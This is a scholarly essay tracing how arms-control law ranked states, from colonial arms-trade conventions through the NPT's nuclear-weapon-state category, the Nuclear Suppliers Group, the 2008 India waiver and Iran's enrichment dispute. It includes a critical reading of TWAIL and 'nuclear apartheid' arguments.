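The victors of the First World War signed a convention on the arms trade at Saint-Germain in 1919, and its preamble names the Brussels Act as one of the agreements that no longer met present conditions. It justifies the new convention by citing the danger of surplus war stocks and the need for "special supervision" in certain parts of the world. Those parts now included all of Africa except Algeria, Libya and South Africa, and extended to Transcaucasia, Persia, the Arabian Peninsula and the Asian lands of the former Ottoman Empire. Elsewhere, governments could buy arms from abroad under licence.

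The convention also barred arms shipments to any country that refused to accept "the tutelage under which it has been placed". The League of Nations used the term "tutelage" for its mandates, under which Britain, France and others governed former German and Ottoman territories until, in theory, the inhabitants could govern themselves. Cooper quotes a sceptical American official who wrote in 1922 that the aim was "to diminish the power of resistance of the natives".

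The United States refused to ratify the convention, mainly because it worried about supplies to Latin American states that had not signed, disliked reporting to a League office, and did not want to regulate private business so closely. (Cooper says that it never ratified the Brussels Act either, but the United States Statutes at Large record that it ratified the act in January 1892.) The convention, which was to have bound the stronger states as well, never came into force. The European powers still informally agreed to apply its rules in Africa and the Middle East, so the controls on weaker territories continued.

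A second attempt, at Geneva in 1925, produced a convention that again set up special zones. Its African zone left out South Africa and Southern Rhodesia, both under white minority rule, along with Egypt, Ethiopia and most of North Africa. Persia was no longer in the land zone, but the conference kept the Persian Gulf in a maritime zone where warships could check small vessels for arms, and the Persian delegates walked out. Other importing states objected to publishing figures on the arms trade because this would reveal their purchases, while producers could arm themselves in secret. China, Egypt and Venezuela ratified without conditions. Other governments made their ratification conditional on certain states also ratifying, and this convention failed too.

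The same conference adopted the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas between its parties and contained no special zones. It came into force in 1928.

Ethiopia complicates any simple account of these controls. It lay inside the Brussels zone but was not an original signatory. Italy sent rifles to its ruler, Menelik II, hoping to make the country a protectorate, and French traders sold him more through the coast. In 1896 his army, equipped partly through this imperial rivalry, defeated Italy at Adwa. When Ethiopia applied to join the League in 1923, the members required it to accept the principles of the 1919 arms convention and to suppress slavery, which was widespread there. Colonial powers set the slavery condition, but enslaved Ethiopians had good reason to want it enforced.

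Two years later Ethiopia's delegates at Geneva had the country removed from the special zone. A ruler with an army and a seat at the conference could therefore change his country's category, though the new status was not secure. When Italy invaded in 1935, it told the League that Ethiopia was a barbarous, slave-holding country unfit for membership. Italy used poison gas despite being a party to the Protocol, and justified this partly by accusing the Ethiopians of using dum-dum bullets.

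### From arms traffic to "rogue states"

Historians long treated the late nineteenth century as an age of free trade in arms. Cooper repeated that view to British MPs in 2011 but later argued against it. In *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade*, Cooper (2018) describes three nested layers of regulation. The innermost was the Brussels Act, which extended an accepted norm against slavery to the arms trade. Officials implemented it more widely than scholars had realized. Around it were many other measures to keep firearms from colonial subjects. The outermost layer was a general practice of deciding "which gradations of people could legitimately own, trade and use which gradations of weapons". He concludes that humanitarian arms control can coexist with racism and imperial violence, which is a more careful claim than saying the humanitarianism was fake.

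Ritu Mathur, a scholar of international relations, argues that colonial powers used humanitarian language tactically to disarm "natives", and that modern arms control and disarmament grew partly from those practices. *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* argues that imperial relations persist in the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, even though the states that negotiated it were formally equal.

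The continuity claim is well founded for 1890 to 1925, when the same powers revised the same controls, cited the earlier text and enlarged the earlier zone. Some of the methods of control lasted longer. Export licensing, which delegates discussed at both Saint-Germain and Geneva, spread in the 1930s, when campaigners against arms merchants also wanted it. Ordinary export licences therefore have partly colonial origins, but this does not make every present use of them colonial.

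The link between controlling arms and spreading civilization is harder to trace after 1945. In 1950 the United States, Britain and France agreed to regulate arms sales to the Middle East, so outside powers were still deciding what a formerly dominated region could buy. But Cooper finds little of the old link there. The three governments talked mostly about a balance between Israel and the Arab states, an idea they took from the Cold War. The hierarchy had survived, but its justification had changed, so a critic who looks only for the old vocabulary would miss it. That vocabulary can also survive without the hierarchy, as in the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which still refers to principles of law that "civilized nations" recognize, a phrase lawyers now read as covering all states.

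Anghie connects the colonial idea of uncivilized states to the "rogue state", a label that American officials applied from the 1990s to governments such as those of Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 listed the marks of such states, including brutality towards their own people, contempt for international law, the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction and the rejection of basic human values. Anghie argues that the war on terrorism repeated the structure of the civilizing mission, in which a powerful state identifies a lawless enemy, declares the ordinary rules inadequate, and claims a right to use force and then to remake the enemy's institutions. The invasion and occupation of Iraq in 2003 followed these steps closely.

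The likeness is strong, but it does not show that the older category produced the newer one. *The Ultimate Coloniser*, by Saadia, Faines and colleagues, also traces the origins of nuclear weapons to colonial notions of power, and points to where governments mined uranium and tested bombs. These facts establish grave and unequal harm, but not that the drafters of later weapons rules took their categories from colonial ones. To show that, a historian would need a text like the preamble of 1919, or evidence of officials who carried the idea from one setting to the other.

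The "rogue" label could also have come from within Europe. The Holy Alliance claimed a right to act against revolutionary governments, and the victors of 1918 disarmed Germany as a guilty state. Simpson uses the term "anti-pluralism" for ranking states in this way, whether the targets are European or colonial. Governments that fear and despise an enemy may develop similar categories independently.

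The standard of civilization classified whole societies and had recognized legal consequences, such as consular courts. "Rogue state", by contrast, was an American policy term for governments, and no treaty gave it legal effect. A government could also lose the "rogue" label faster than a society could satisfy nineteenth-century jurists. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and the United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, although Muammar Gaddafi was still in power and the form of government had not changed. As with the standard of civilization, however, a great power decided whether the change was enough.

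## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty created recognized weapon states

The NPT divides states into two legal classes solely by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, without mentioning civilization, character or form of government. The treaty calls the five that had done so nuclear-weapon states: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however advanced its technology.

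### The terms of the bargain

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Diplomats often call it a grand bargain because most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The table sets out the main provisions, using the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. "Safeguards" are the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

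| Article | Who owes the duty | What they owe | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone; not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them | All other parties |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them | All other parties |
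| III(1) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | To accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities | All other parties, with the IAEA as inspector |
| III(2) | Every party | To supply nuclear material and specialized equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | All other parties |
| IV | Every party, especially those with the technology | To facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses | All parties, with regard to the needs of developing areas |
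| VI | Every party | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All other parties |
| IX(3) | Nobody | No duty: defines a weapon state by the 1967 cut-off | Applies to all |
| X(2) | Nobody | No duty: after 25 years, a majority of the parties decides how long the treaty will last | Binds all |

Article II forbids most states to have nuclear weapons, while Article I only stops the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from passing them on. No article limits how many warheads the five may build or how far they may improve them. Article I's ban on assistance covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, so the United States has been able to keep sharing weapon design information with Britain.

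Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. IAEA inspectors visit civilian sites in non-nuclear-weapon states and account for the material there. The five nuclear-weapon states have let inspectors into some of their civilian sites, but only voluntarily. Nobody inspects compliance with Article VI. The article sets no deadline, does not define an effective measure, and applies to every party, so Botswana has the same duty to negotiate as Russia.

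The wording of the ban is also open to dispute because, as Hamidi points out in *Law as discursive resource* (2019), the treaty never defines "manufacture". Read narrowly, the word covers only the completion of a weapon, but read broadly, it may also cover enriching uranium, which can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. A broader reading of Article II therefore weakens the "inalienable" right to peaceful technology in Article IV.

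### A class that closed before the treaty opened

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that has "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1967. The drafters tied this status to a past event rather than to current possession, which would have let the membership change as states armed or disarmed. The cut-off fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no other state could qualify by then.

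India, which exploded a nuclear device in 1974, could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. France and China stayed out until 1992 but could still join as weapon states. The status is also hard to lose. Britain would keep it even after dismantling every warhead, because it exploded a nuclear device in 1952, and Article II would still not apply to it.

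Setting the cutoff date in the past had a practical advantage, since a later date would have rewarded any government that managed to test in time. But it also means that no other state can ever meet the NPT's criterion, so in practice the criterion works like the UN Charter's list of five permanent members. The treaty's wording seems closer to Kooijmans's principle that a test for giving some states more weight should apply equally to all, because it states a criterion instead of naming states.

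The treaty's drafters defined nuclear-weapon states by which states had already tested nuclear weapons, rather than simply copying the Charter's ranking. The five states they recognized are now also the five permanent members of the Security Council, but the two lists did not match until 1971, when the government in Beijing took over China's UN seat. In 1968, Beijing had the bomb while the government in Taiwan held the seat.

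Recognizing more nuclear-weapon states would require amending the treaty. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including all five recognized weapon states and every other party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The five therefore have a permanent veto, and non-nuclear-weapon states have one only while they sit on the Board.

### Eighteen nations in Geneva

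Hamidi studied how governments arrived at these classes by reading the transcripts of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which met in Geneva from 1962 to 1969. Its members were five Western states, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned states: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France was a member but sent nobody, and China did not belong, so two of the five states that gained recognized status under the treaty took no part in the committee that drafted it. The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated with each other in parallel and presented identical drafts in August 1967.

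Hamidi traces the distinction to UN resolutions that Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began to propose in 1958, rather than to either superpower. Ireland was not on the committee, but the non-nuclear delegates referred to its earlier diplomacy when they tried to explain what their own status meant.

The American draft of August 1965 resembled the final treaty, except that it contained no commitment to disarm. The US delegate, William Foster, said his government was ready to agree to cuts in nuclear stockpiles but added, "we do not believe they should wait on this treaty". The United States wanted to pursue non-proliferation and disarmament at the same time, without making either a condition of the other.

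Delegates disagreed over which states would count as nuclear under the Soviet draft. A British delegate complained that the phrase "state possessing nuclear weapons" might cover a state that merely had custody of one. A non-nuclear party could then gain nuclear status by borrowing a weapon from a country outside the treaty, even if it had no power to use or move it. The Soviet side worried instead about the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear missiles that the United States was considering and that NATO members would operate together. Poland's delegate warned that such arrangements would create "semi-nuclear" states.

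The final definition deals with the British case, because a state that borrows nuclear weapons has neither manufactured nor exploded one. It does much less to address alliances. V.C. Trivedi, the Indian delegate, objected that there could not be three categories of nations: nuclear states, non-nuclear states allied with them, and non-nuclear states without such allies. He wanted to abolish all these differences eventually. The treaty recognizes only two classes, but a non-nuclear state under an American or Soviet guarantee was in a very different position from India, which had fought a war with China in 1962 and had no nuclear ally.

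India pressed for a disarmament timetable but did not get one. The non-aligned states won a disarmament clause, which the American draft had left out, but its wording in Article VI is vague.

Ethiopia objected on development grounds. American and Soviet engineers were then experimenting with "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which they hoped to use to dig canals and harbours or release natural gas. Ethiopia's delegate, Zelleke, accepted that the device for such work was the same as a weapon, which he called ironic. But he was "greatly disturbed" that the treaty would ban peaceful devices too, because a developing country needed to explore every avenue. The ban stayed, for the sound technical reason Zelleke had described. In compensation, Article V said the weapon states would make any benefits of peaceful explosions available to the others at low cost, with no charge for research. These services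 were never provided, and both superpowers eventually gave up their programmes.

### Building an identity around having no bomb

Hamidi's most original claim is that weaker states adopted the label "non-nuclear" as an identity. Sweden and Poland spoke of a "non-nuclear club". Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers", as if doing without the bomb were a source of strength, and Sweden also used the term "non-great". Brazil's delegate described his country as non-aligned, non-nuclear and developing. India spoke of a "third side" beyond the Western and Soviet blocs. Romania went further and claimed that "every people" had an inalienable right to the benefits of nuclear energy, although the text that followed gave the right to states.

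The label "non-nuclear states" was attractive because the Non-Aligned Movement was being founded in the same years, and nuclear disarmament was one of the few causes its members shared. But each time they defined themselves this way, they affirmed that dividing states into nuclear and non-nuclear was right. In Hamidi's view, this unintentionally strengthened the hierarchy and helps explain why the treaty has lasted despite constant conflict over its terms.

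Her evidence shows that delegates talked in this way, but it is weaker on how much the talk mattered. She looked especially for passages with an "us v. them" tone and does not report how common they were across the committee's well over three hundred meetings. Some speakers also had other motives. Poland told the committee that non-nuclear status was not discriminatory, but it had a pressing interest in keeping West Germany away from NATO's nuclear weapons. Delegates who want concessions from two superpowers also have good reason to present themselves as a group, whether or not they feel a common identity.

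Even so, the finding shows that other states helped shape the treaty rather than simply obeying terms drafted by the five weapon states. A small neutral country proposed the distinction between weapon states and others, and non-aligned states gave it a positive meaning and obtained Article VI. But they failed to win a disarmament timetable, a limit on existing arsenals or inspection on equal terms, the concessions that would have constrained the weapon states most. They had much less influence over the terms for weapon states than over the terms for everyone else.

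The UN General Assembly vote in June 1968 was similarly mixed. According to the record the IAEA printed, 95 states supported the resolution on the treaty, 4 opposed it (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstained. Most newly independent states voted in favour, including Indonesia, Ghana, Kenya and Pakistan. Five of the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee, including Ethiopia, also voted yes, while Brazil, Burma and India abstained. Support was weaker in Africa than in the rest of the world. Twenty-four African states voted for the resolution, but 15 of the 25 governments that opposed it or abstained were also African. Voting yes did not oblige a state to join the treaty, and Pakistan and Israel both voted yes but never joined.

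Simpson's definition of legalized hegemony includes recognition by lesser powers, so evidence that these states helped to build the ranking supports the label. The NPT fits the rest of the definition better than the Washington Naval Treaty did. The five nuclear-weapon states have equal status among themselves, and they have both privileges (exemption from Articles II and III(1) and a permanent veto over amendments) and duties (under Articles I and VI).

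Whether the hierarchy was imposed depends on what alternatives the weaker states had. Neither superpower was offering to disarm first. Defenders of the NPT argue that a government that feared its neighbour's bomb more than Washington's could sincerely prefer an unequal treaty to none. Such a government could still resent having only those choices. A TWAIL critic can fairly say that the terms reflected unequal power. But claiming that the non-nuclear states had no part in creating the classes would repeat an old habit of treating them as passive recipients of international law.

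### "Nuclear apartheid"

Trivedi introduced the phrase in Geneva in 1967, but he used it differently from most people who have repeated it since. He said civil nuclear powers could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" that held back their economies. By his account, India could accept a division between states with and without the bomb, but not one that kept poorer countries from civilian technology. Ethiopia's complaint was similar.

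The comparison to apartheid was well chosen because it linked two causes of the Bandung conference, which had condemned racial discrimination, with South Africa in mind, and called for a ban on nuclear weapons. It was also an accusation that the great powers were using law to fix people in separate ranks, the practice that made the South African system so notorious.

By 1998 the meaning had reversed. After India tested nuclear weapons that year, Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, defended the decision in an article entitled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He treated the division that Trivedi had said India could tolerate as an injustice, and India's bomb as a protest against it. Pakistan has used the same argument for staying outside the treaty, but in Hamidi's account it wants recognition as a weapon state. India also sought that recognition when it negotiated a nuclear agreement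 with the United States in 2005, and settled for being called "responsible". Each government objected mainly to its own place in the lower class of states, and neither position would abolish the higher class.

Shampa Biswas had raised this problem in 2001, in an article on India's use of the phrase. According to Hamidi, Biswas thought that those who used the language of apartheid claimed "democratic entitlements" for sovereign states while ignoring the "fundamentally undemocratic character of nuclear weapons". A government can truthfully invoke racial inequality in world politics, but it then uses the complaint to justify a weapon meant to threaten whole populations. A few leaders decide whether to use that weapon, and its costs fall partly on the citizens in whose name the government spoke. Biswas later observed that nuclear weapons had done little to relieve poverty in countries such as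 India, Pakistan and North Korea.

The charge of hierarchy can still be true despite her warning, and Biswas pursues it at length in her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014). In an interview about the book, she calls herself a nuclear abolitionist. She does not doubt the good intentions of the officials, scientists and campaigners who work on non-proliferation, but she argues that the system keeps people hopeful about disarmament while drawing attention away from those who gain from the existing order. For example, she describes negotiations with Iran, which look like talks between equal sovereigns, as powerful states using sanctions to make a much poorer country abandon any nuclear ambitions, though nearly all of those states have arsenals they do not intend to give up. She also opposes an Iranian bomb, because she thinks it would hurt Iranians most.

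Biswas also responds to the international relations scholar William Walker, who defended the NPT as an achievement of the Enlightenment, an order based on reason and restraint. She partly agrees, but argues that the historical Enlightenment also ranked peoples and assumed that reason was centered in Europe. She finds the same assumption in writers who worry about irrational actors with nuclear weapons and nearly always place those actors outside the West.

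Biswas's most distinctive argument is that the NPT, by restraining weapons while promoting reactors, has made nuclear production in general seem normal. Trivedi and Zelleke treated peaceful nuclear technology as the benefit that weaker states had to protect, but Biswas sees it as another source of harm to miners and to the communities that live with the waste. She also describes nuclear weapons as fetish commodities, borrowing Marx's idea that people see an object's value as lying in the object itself and lose sight of the labour behind it. In her account, governments still want a weapon they can hardly use, and their fascination with it hides the mines, test sites and corporate contracts that produce it. She points to 2,051 test explosions in addition to the two bombs dropped on Japan.

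Biswas identifies victims better than she judges the treaty. Uranium mining and most of the tests would have taken place without the NPT, and many took place before it. To show that the treaty made matters worse, she would have to compare it with a world in which more states had felt free to build bombs, with mines and test sites of their own. Her strongest point, that a people can lose whether its government stays in the treaty's lower class or escapes from it, does not depend on this comparison.

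The apartheid analogy has two further weaknesses. South Africa's black majority never agreed to apartheid and could not withdraw from it, while a party can leave the NPT with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Race also does not explain exactly which states the treaty recognized as nuclear-weapon states, since they included China, which was poor, Asian and communist. Hamidi, citing the historian Shane Maddock, accepts that Western officials long regarded non-Western states as unfit for nuclear weapons. That attitude may well have affected how hard they worked to stop particular countries from acquiring them, but the legal test in Article IX(3) does not depend on it.

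### Permanent status and the disarmament duty

Article X(2) gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995, at a conference in New York, they extended it indefinitely, and with it the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The five nuclear-weapon states could not have outvoted the others, so the result again depended on the non-nuclear states. In return, the non-nuclear states obtained a stronger review process and a set of agreed principles, one of which called for a treaty banning nuclear tests to be completed by the end of 1996. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on time, but it has still not come into force.

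The decision to extend the treaty indefinitely reduced the non-nuclear states' leverage somewhat. Under a system of fixed terms, they could have asked for progress on disarmament before each renewal. Now their renunciation of nuclear weapons has no time limit, and the duty to disarm continues without a deadline. They can still threaten to withdraw, but that would expose them to suspicion and perhaps to attack.

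It is unclear whether the NPT's indefinite extension made the five states' possession of nuclear weapons permanently lawful. The treaty does not forbid them to have the weapons, but it does not give them a right to keep them either, and Article VI makes sense only if possession is supposed to end. Non-nuclear states therefore insist that the extension does not allow the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The World Court has also given its view of what Article VI requires, but it cannot force any state to disarm.

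The New START treaty, which set equal ceilings for the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Ballawar (2026), in *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*, calls this the first time since the early 1970s that no binding limits have governed the American and Russian strategic forces. That is a slight overstatement, because the first agreement on offensive arms lapsed in 1977, its successor never came into force, and the next binding ceilings took effect only in 1994. The loss is still serious, because the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that there were 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Russia proposed that both sides observe the old limits for another year, and when the NPT's parties met in New York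 in April, Russia and China were still urging Washington to consider it.

That meeting, the eleventh Review Conference, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The parties meet about every five years to assess how the treaty is working, and they adopt final documents only by consensus. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia blocked it over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

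The obstacle at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said that the United States insisted on keeping it, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Article II of the treaty already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons while it remains a party, but "never" would have gone further because any party can withdraw.

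Observers disagree about how much the quarrel over Iran explains the failure of the review conference's draft document. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) sees a conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, like the two before it. In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, Wan (2026) thinks this explanation hides the draft's shortcomings. Goodman is probably right about why the document failed, but Wan's point matters more for the disarmament duty, because earlier bargaining had already removed most of what the non-nuclear states wanted. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five weapon states, despite their hostility to one another, worked together to delete specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons.

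The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that, between the first draft and the last, negotiators removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, no first use and a successor to New START, as well as criticism of expanding arsenals. They also removed the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. In the final version, they asked for "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The United States said it had been prepared to accept this text. Even without the dispute over Iran, the conference would have asked very little of the weapon states.

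The allied states that had worried Trivedi also came up again in the negotiations. Non-aligned and other governments criticized the stationing of American nuclear weapons in Europe. According to Sethi and Samudra (2026), the passage on such arrangements was reduced to a non-committal reference to "existing and evolving" ones, then removed. Less than two months before the conference, France had announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners.

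The majority had one success when the many states that favour the nuclear test ban kept support for it in the draft, despite a US attempt to remove it. Attendance may have limited what non-nuclear states could do on other issues. Flatoff and Kimball count diplomats from 130 states, while the UN counts 191 parties to the treaty, so nearly a third seem to have been absent. Small and poor countries often lack the staff for a four-week conference in New York, but the attendance total doesn't show whether they were the ones missing.

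*A Broken Bargain*, by the British disarmament think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the NPT's linked obligations on disarmament and non-proliferation as separate, so that the two no longer support each other. The trend may be real, but the idea of separating them goes back to the treaty negotiations, when Foster told the Geneva committee that neither should wait for the other. The non-aligned states got both into one treaty but did not make either depend on the other. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the weapon states were wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless.

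## How weapon programmes outside the recognized five are treated

Four states have nuclear weapons but are not among the five the NPT recognizes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Apart from requiring safeguards on exports to such states, the treaty has almost no rules for them. Governments have settled the rest through export agreements, Security Council votes and private bargains. Critics charge that these decisions depend on how acceptable a government is to the great powers rather than on a single legal rule. They usually compare India, which has nuclear weapons and can buy foreign reactors, with Iran, which has no known nuclear weapons and has faced years of UN sanctions. If a government's politics or temperament really decides such cases, they are examples of Simpson's anti-pluralism.

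### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the main nuclear supplier club, an informal group of exporting states that agree which technology to withhold from others. It began as a response to India, which in May 1974 exploded a device that it called peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it. The United States had supplied heavy water for the programme. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy".

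The NPT's export safeguards did not cover know-how, and the treaty did not bind France, a major exporter that had refused to join. Kissinger's advisers offered him a large public conference or a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the smaller meeting. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). French diplomats had feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, which later became the main complaint against the NSG, but Kissinger won them over by promising that the group would act only by consensus.

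The American papers give two motives for opposing the spread of nuclear capabilities. A 1974 State Department study based its case on the danger of nuclear war, but it also warned that proliferation would give other nations a "sense of greater independence" and reduce American influence. A TWAIL critic could cite that warning as clear evidence of the second motive, though officials evidently believed in the danger of war too.

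The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have no force in international law, and each member applies them through its own export licensing. A company that wants to export a reactor part applies to its own government. If the part is on the group's "trigger list", the government should approve the sale only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on it and promises not to use it for a nuclear explosive. Members should show extra restraint in exporting equipment for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, because both can produce bomb material. A second list, added in 1992, covers goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

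In 1992 the members also agreed to require full-scope safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Under this rule, importers must open all their nuclear activities to inspection, not just the imported item. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT already had this duty, so the new condition mainly affected India, Israel and Pakistan.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) counts 48 participating governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). They include Argentina, Brazil and China, so the NSG is no longer limited to rich Western states and the Soviet Union. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a new member must accept all the guidelines and needs the agreement of every existing member. An outsider can therefore join only by accepting rules it had no part in writing.

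Excluded governments say this is lawmaking without them, because a country that cannot build its own reactors has to accept the group's terms whether or not it consented to them. Members answer that no state has a right to buy a reactor and a sovereign exporter may refuse any customer. This answer works well against India, which had no treaty claim to nuclear trade, but less well against an NPT party seeking enrichment technology, because Article IV promised such parties the "fullest possible exchange". In Simpson's terms, the guidelines are consistent with the weaker version of legislative equality, since they formally bind no state without its consent, but not with the stronger one.

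When the NPT's parties extended the treaty in 1995, they also endorsed one of the group's rules, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supplies. A later exception for a state outside the treaty would therefore disregard a principle that most of the world's governments had adopted.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council has imposed export controls on every state directly. It unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, a few months after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members. The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to pass criminal laws against such activity, guard and account for sensitive materials, and maintain effective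 border and export controls.

Resolution 1540 bound more than 190 states because fifteen governments voted for it, whereas a treaty with the same terms would have bound only the states that ratified it. The five permanent members had negotiated much of the text among themselves before the vote. India, which was not on the Council, objected to the Council acting as a legislature. Pakistan was a member, and its ambassador made a similar objection before voting in favour.

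This resolution is probably the clearest case of unequal lawmaking in this field, although the duties it imposes are equal. The United States must keep its materials from traffickers just as Malawi must, and the resolution reserves no technology for the five. The practical burden differs, since a small customs service has to learn to identify goods that its country may never have produced. The resolution also concerns private actors and does not address existing state arsenals.

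### India's exemption from the rule it inspired

In July 2005 President George W. Bush announced that he would "work to achieve full civil nuclear energy cooperation with India" (Kerr 2010, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*). The United States had stopped nuclear exports to India a few years after India's 1974 nuclear test and urged others to do the same. Under the new plan, India would divide its nuclear sites into civil and military ones and open the civil ones to inspectors. A senior American official argued in *Testimony of Robert Joseph* that this would show India was ready to take full responsibility for preventing proliferation from its civil programme. Washington also wanted a partner in Asia as China's power grew. According to SIPRI's 2006 yearbook, the main advantage for India, apart from recognition, was technical help with nuclear energy.

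Because India would not accept full-scope safeguards, the plan needed an exception from the NSG. The group's members met in Vienna in August 2008 but could not agree, as RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported. They met again the next month and adopted a statement by consensus on 6 September. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had openly opposed the deal. Each of the six had the same power as Washington to block the decision, but none used it. Ireland settled for formally stating its understanding that no member then intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology.

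The waiver, in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), begins with commitments that India had made "voluntarily". These include:

- separating its civil from its military sites and accepting IAEA safeguards on the civil ones
- signing an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, for those civil sites
- withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that lack it
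- following the NSG's export guidelines
- continuing its own moratorium on nuclear tests

In return, members may sell India trigger-list items for safeguarded civil facilities, despite the full-scope rule. Exports for enrichment and reprocessing remain subject to the usual restraint. Members must notify one another of approved sales and consult if any member thinks circumstances require it. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports that no clause mentions a future Indian test. The Arms Control Association argued that suppliers would stop selling after a test anyway, which is likely, but each government would decide for itself.

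India accepted no limit on its warheads and kept its military sites closed. Imported fuel for its power stations also left more of its scarce domestic uranium available for bombs. But its nuclear trade had been restricted for 34 years, a substantial penalty for a country short of energy. The waiver also brought more of its reactors under inspection. The United States gained less commercially than its diplomatic effort might suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011), India had reached agreements with many foreign suppliers by early 2011, but American companies had not begun to trade. Their main worry was an Indian law that could make them liable for accidents.

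The waiver names only India, so other governments cannot qualify by making the same commitments. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. Limiting the waiver to one country is a weakness even if India deserved the exception, because a general test could have rewarded the same behaviour without creating a special status.

Some defences of India's nuclear weapons rest on arguments that are too broad. In *Dissecting the Arbitrariness in The Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Kataruka argues that India's right to self-defence entitles it to nuclear weapons, and that every UN member may possess them as long as any state does. His main example is India, which has nuclear-armed neighbours, but his conclusion would equally allow Iran to have nuclear weapons.

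### Iran and the right to enrich

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about three to five per cent, and a bomb generally uses about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce either, so a state with an enrichment plant has done much of the work towards a weapon even if it has no plan to build one. Iran says that Article IV of the NPT gives it a right to enrich for peaceful purposes. Hamidi notes that the United States has repeatedly denied this.

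Iran joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1970 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. In 2002 an exile group revealed a large enrichment site at Natanz, and inspectors later established that Iran had hidden nuclear activities for about eighteen years. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed a preparatory stage in August 2005. The following month the IAEA's board passed a resolution finding that Iran's many reporting failures amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Twenty-two members voted in favour, including India, which had reached its own agreement with Bush two months earlier. Venezuela voted against and twelve members abstained.

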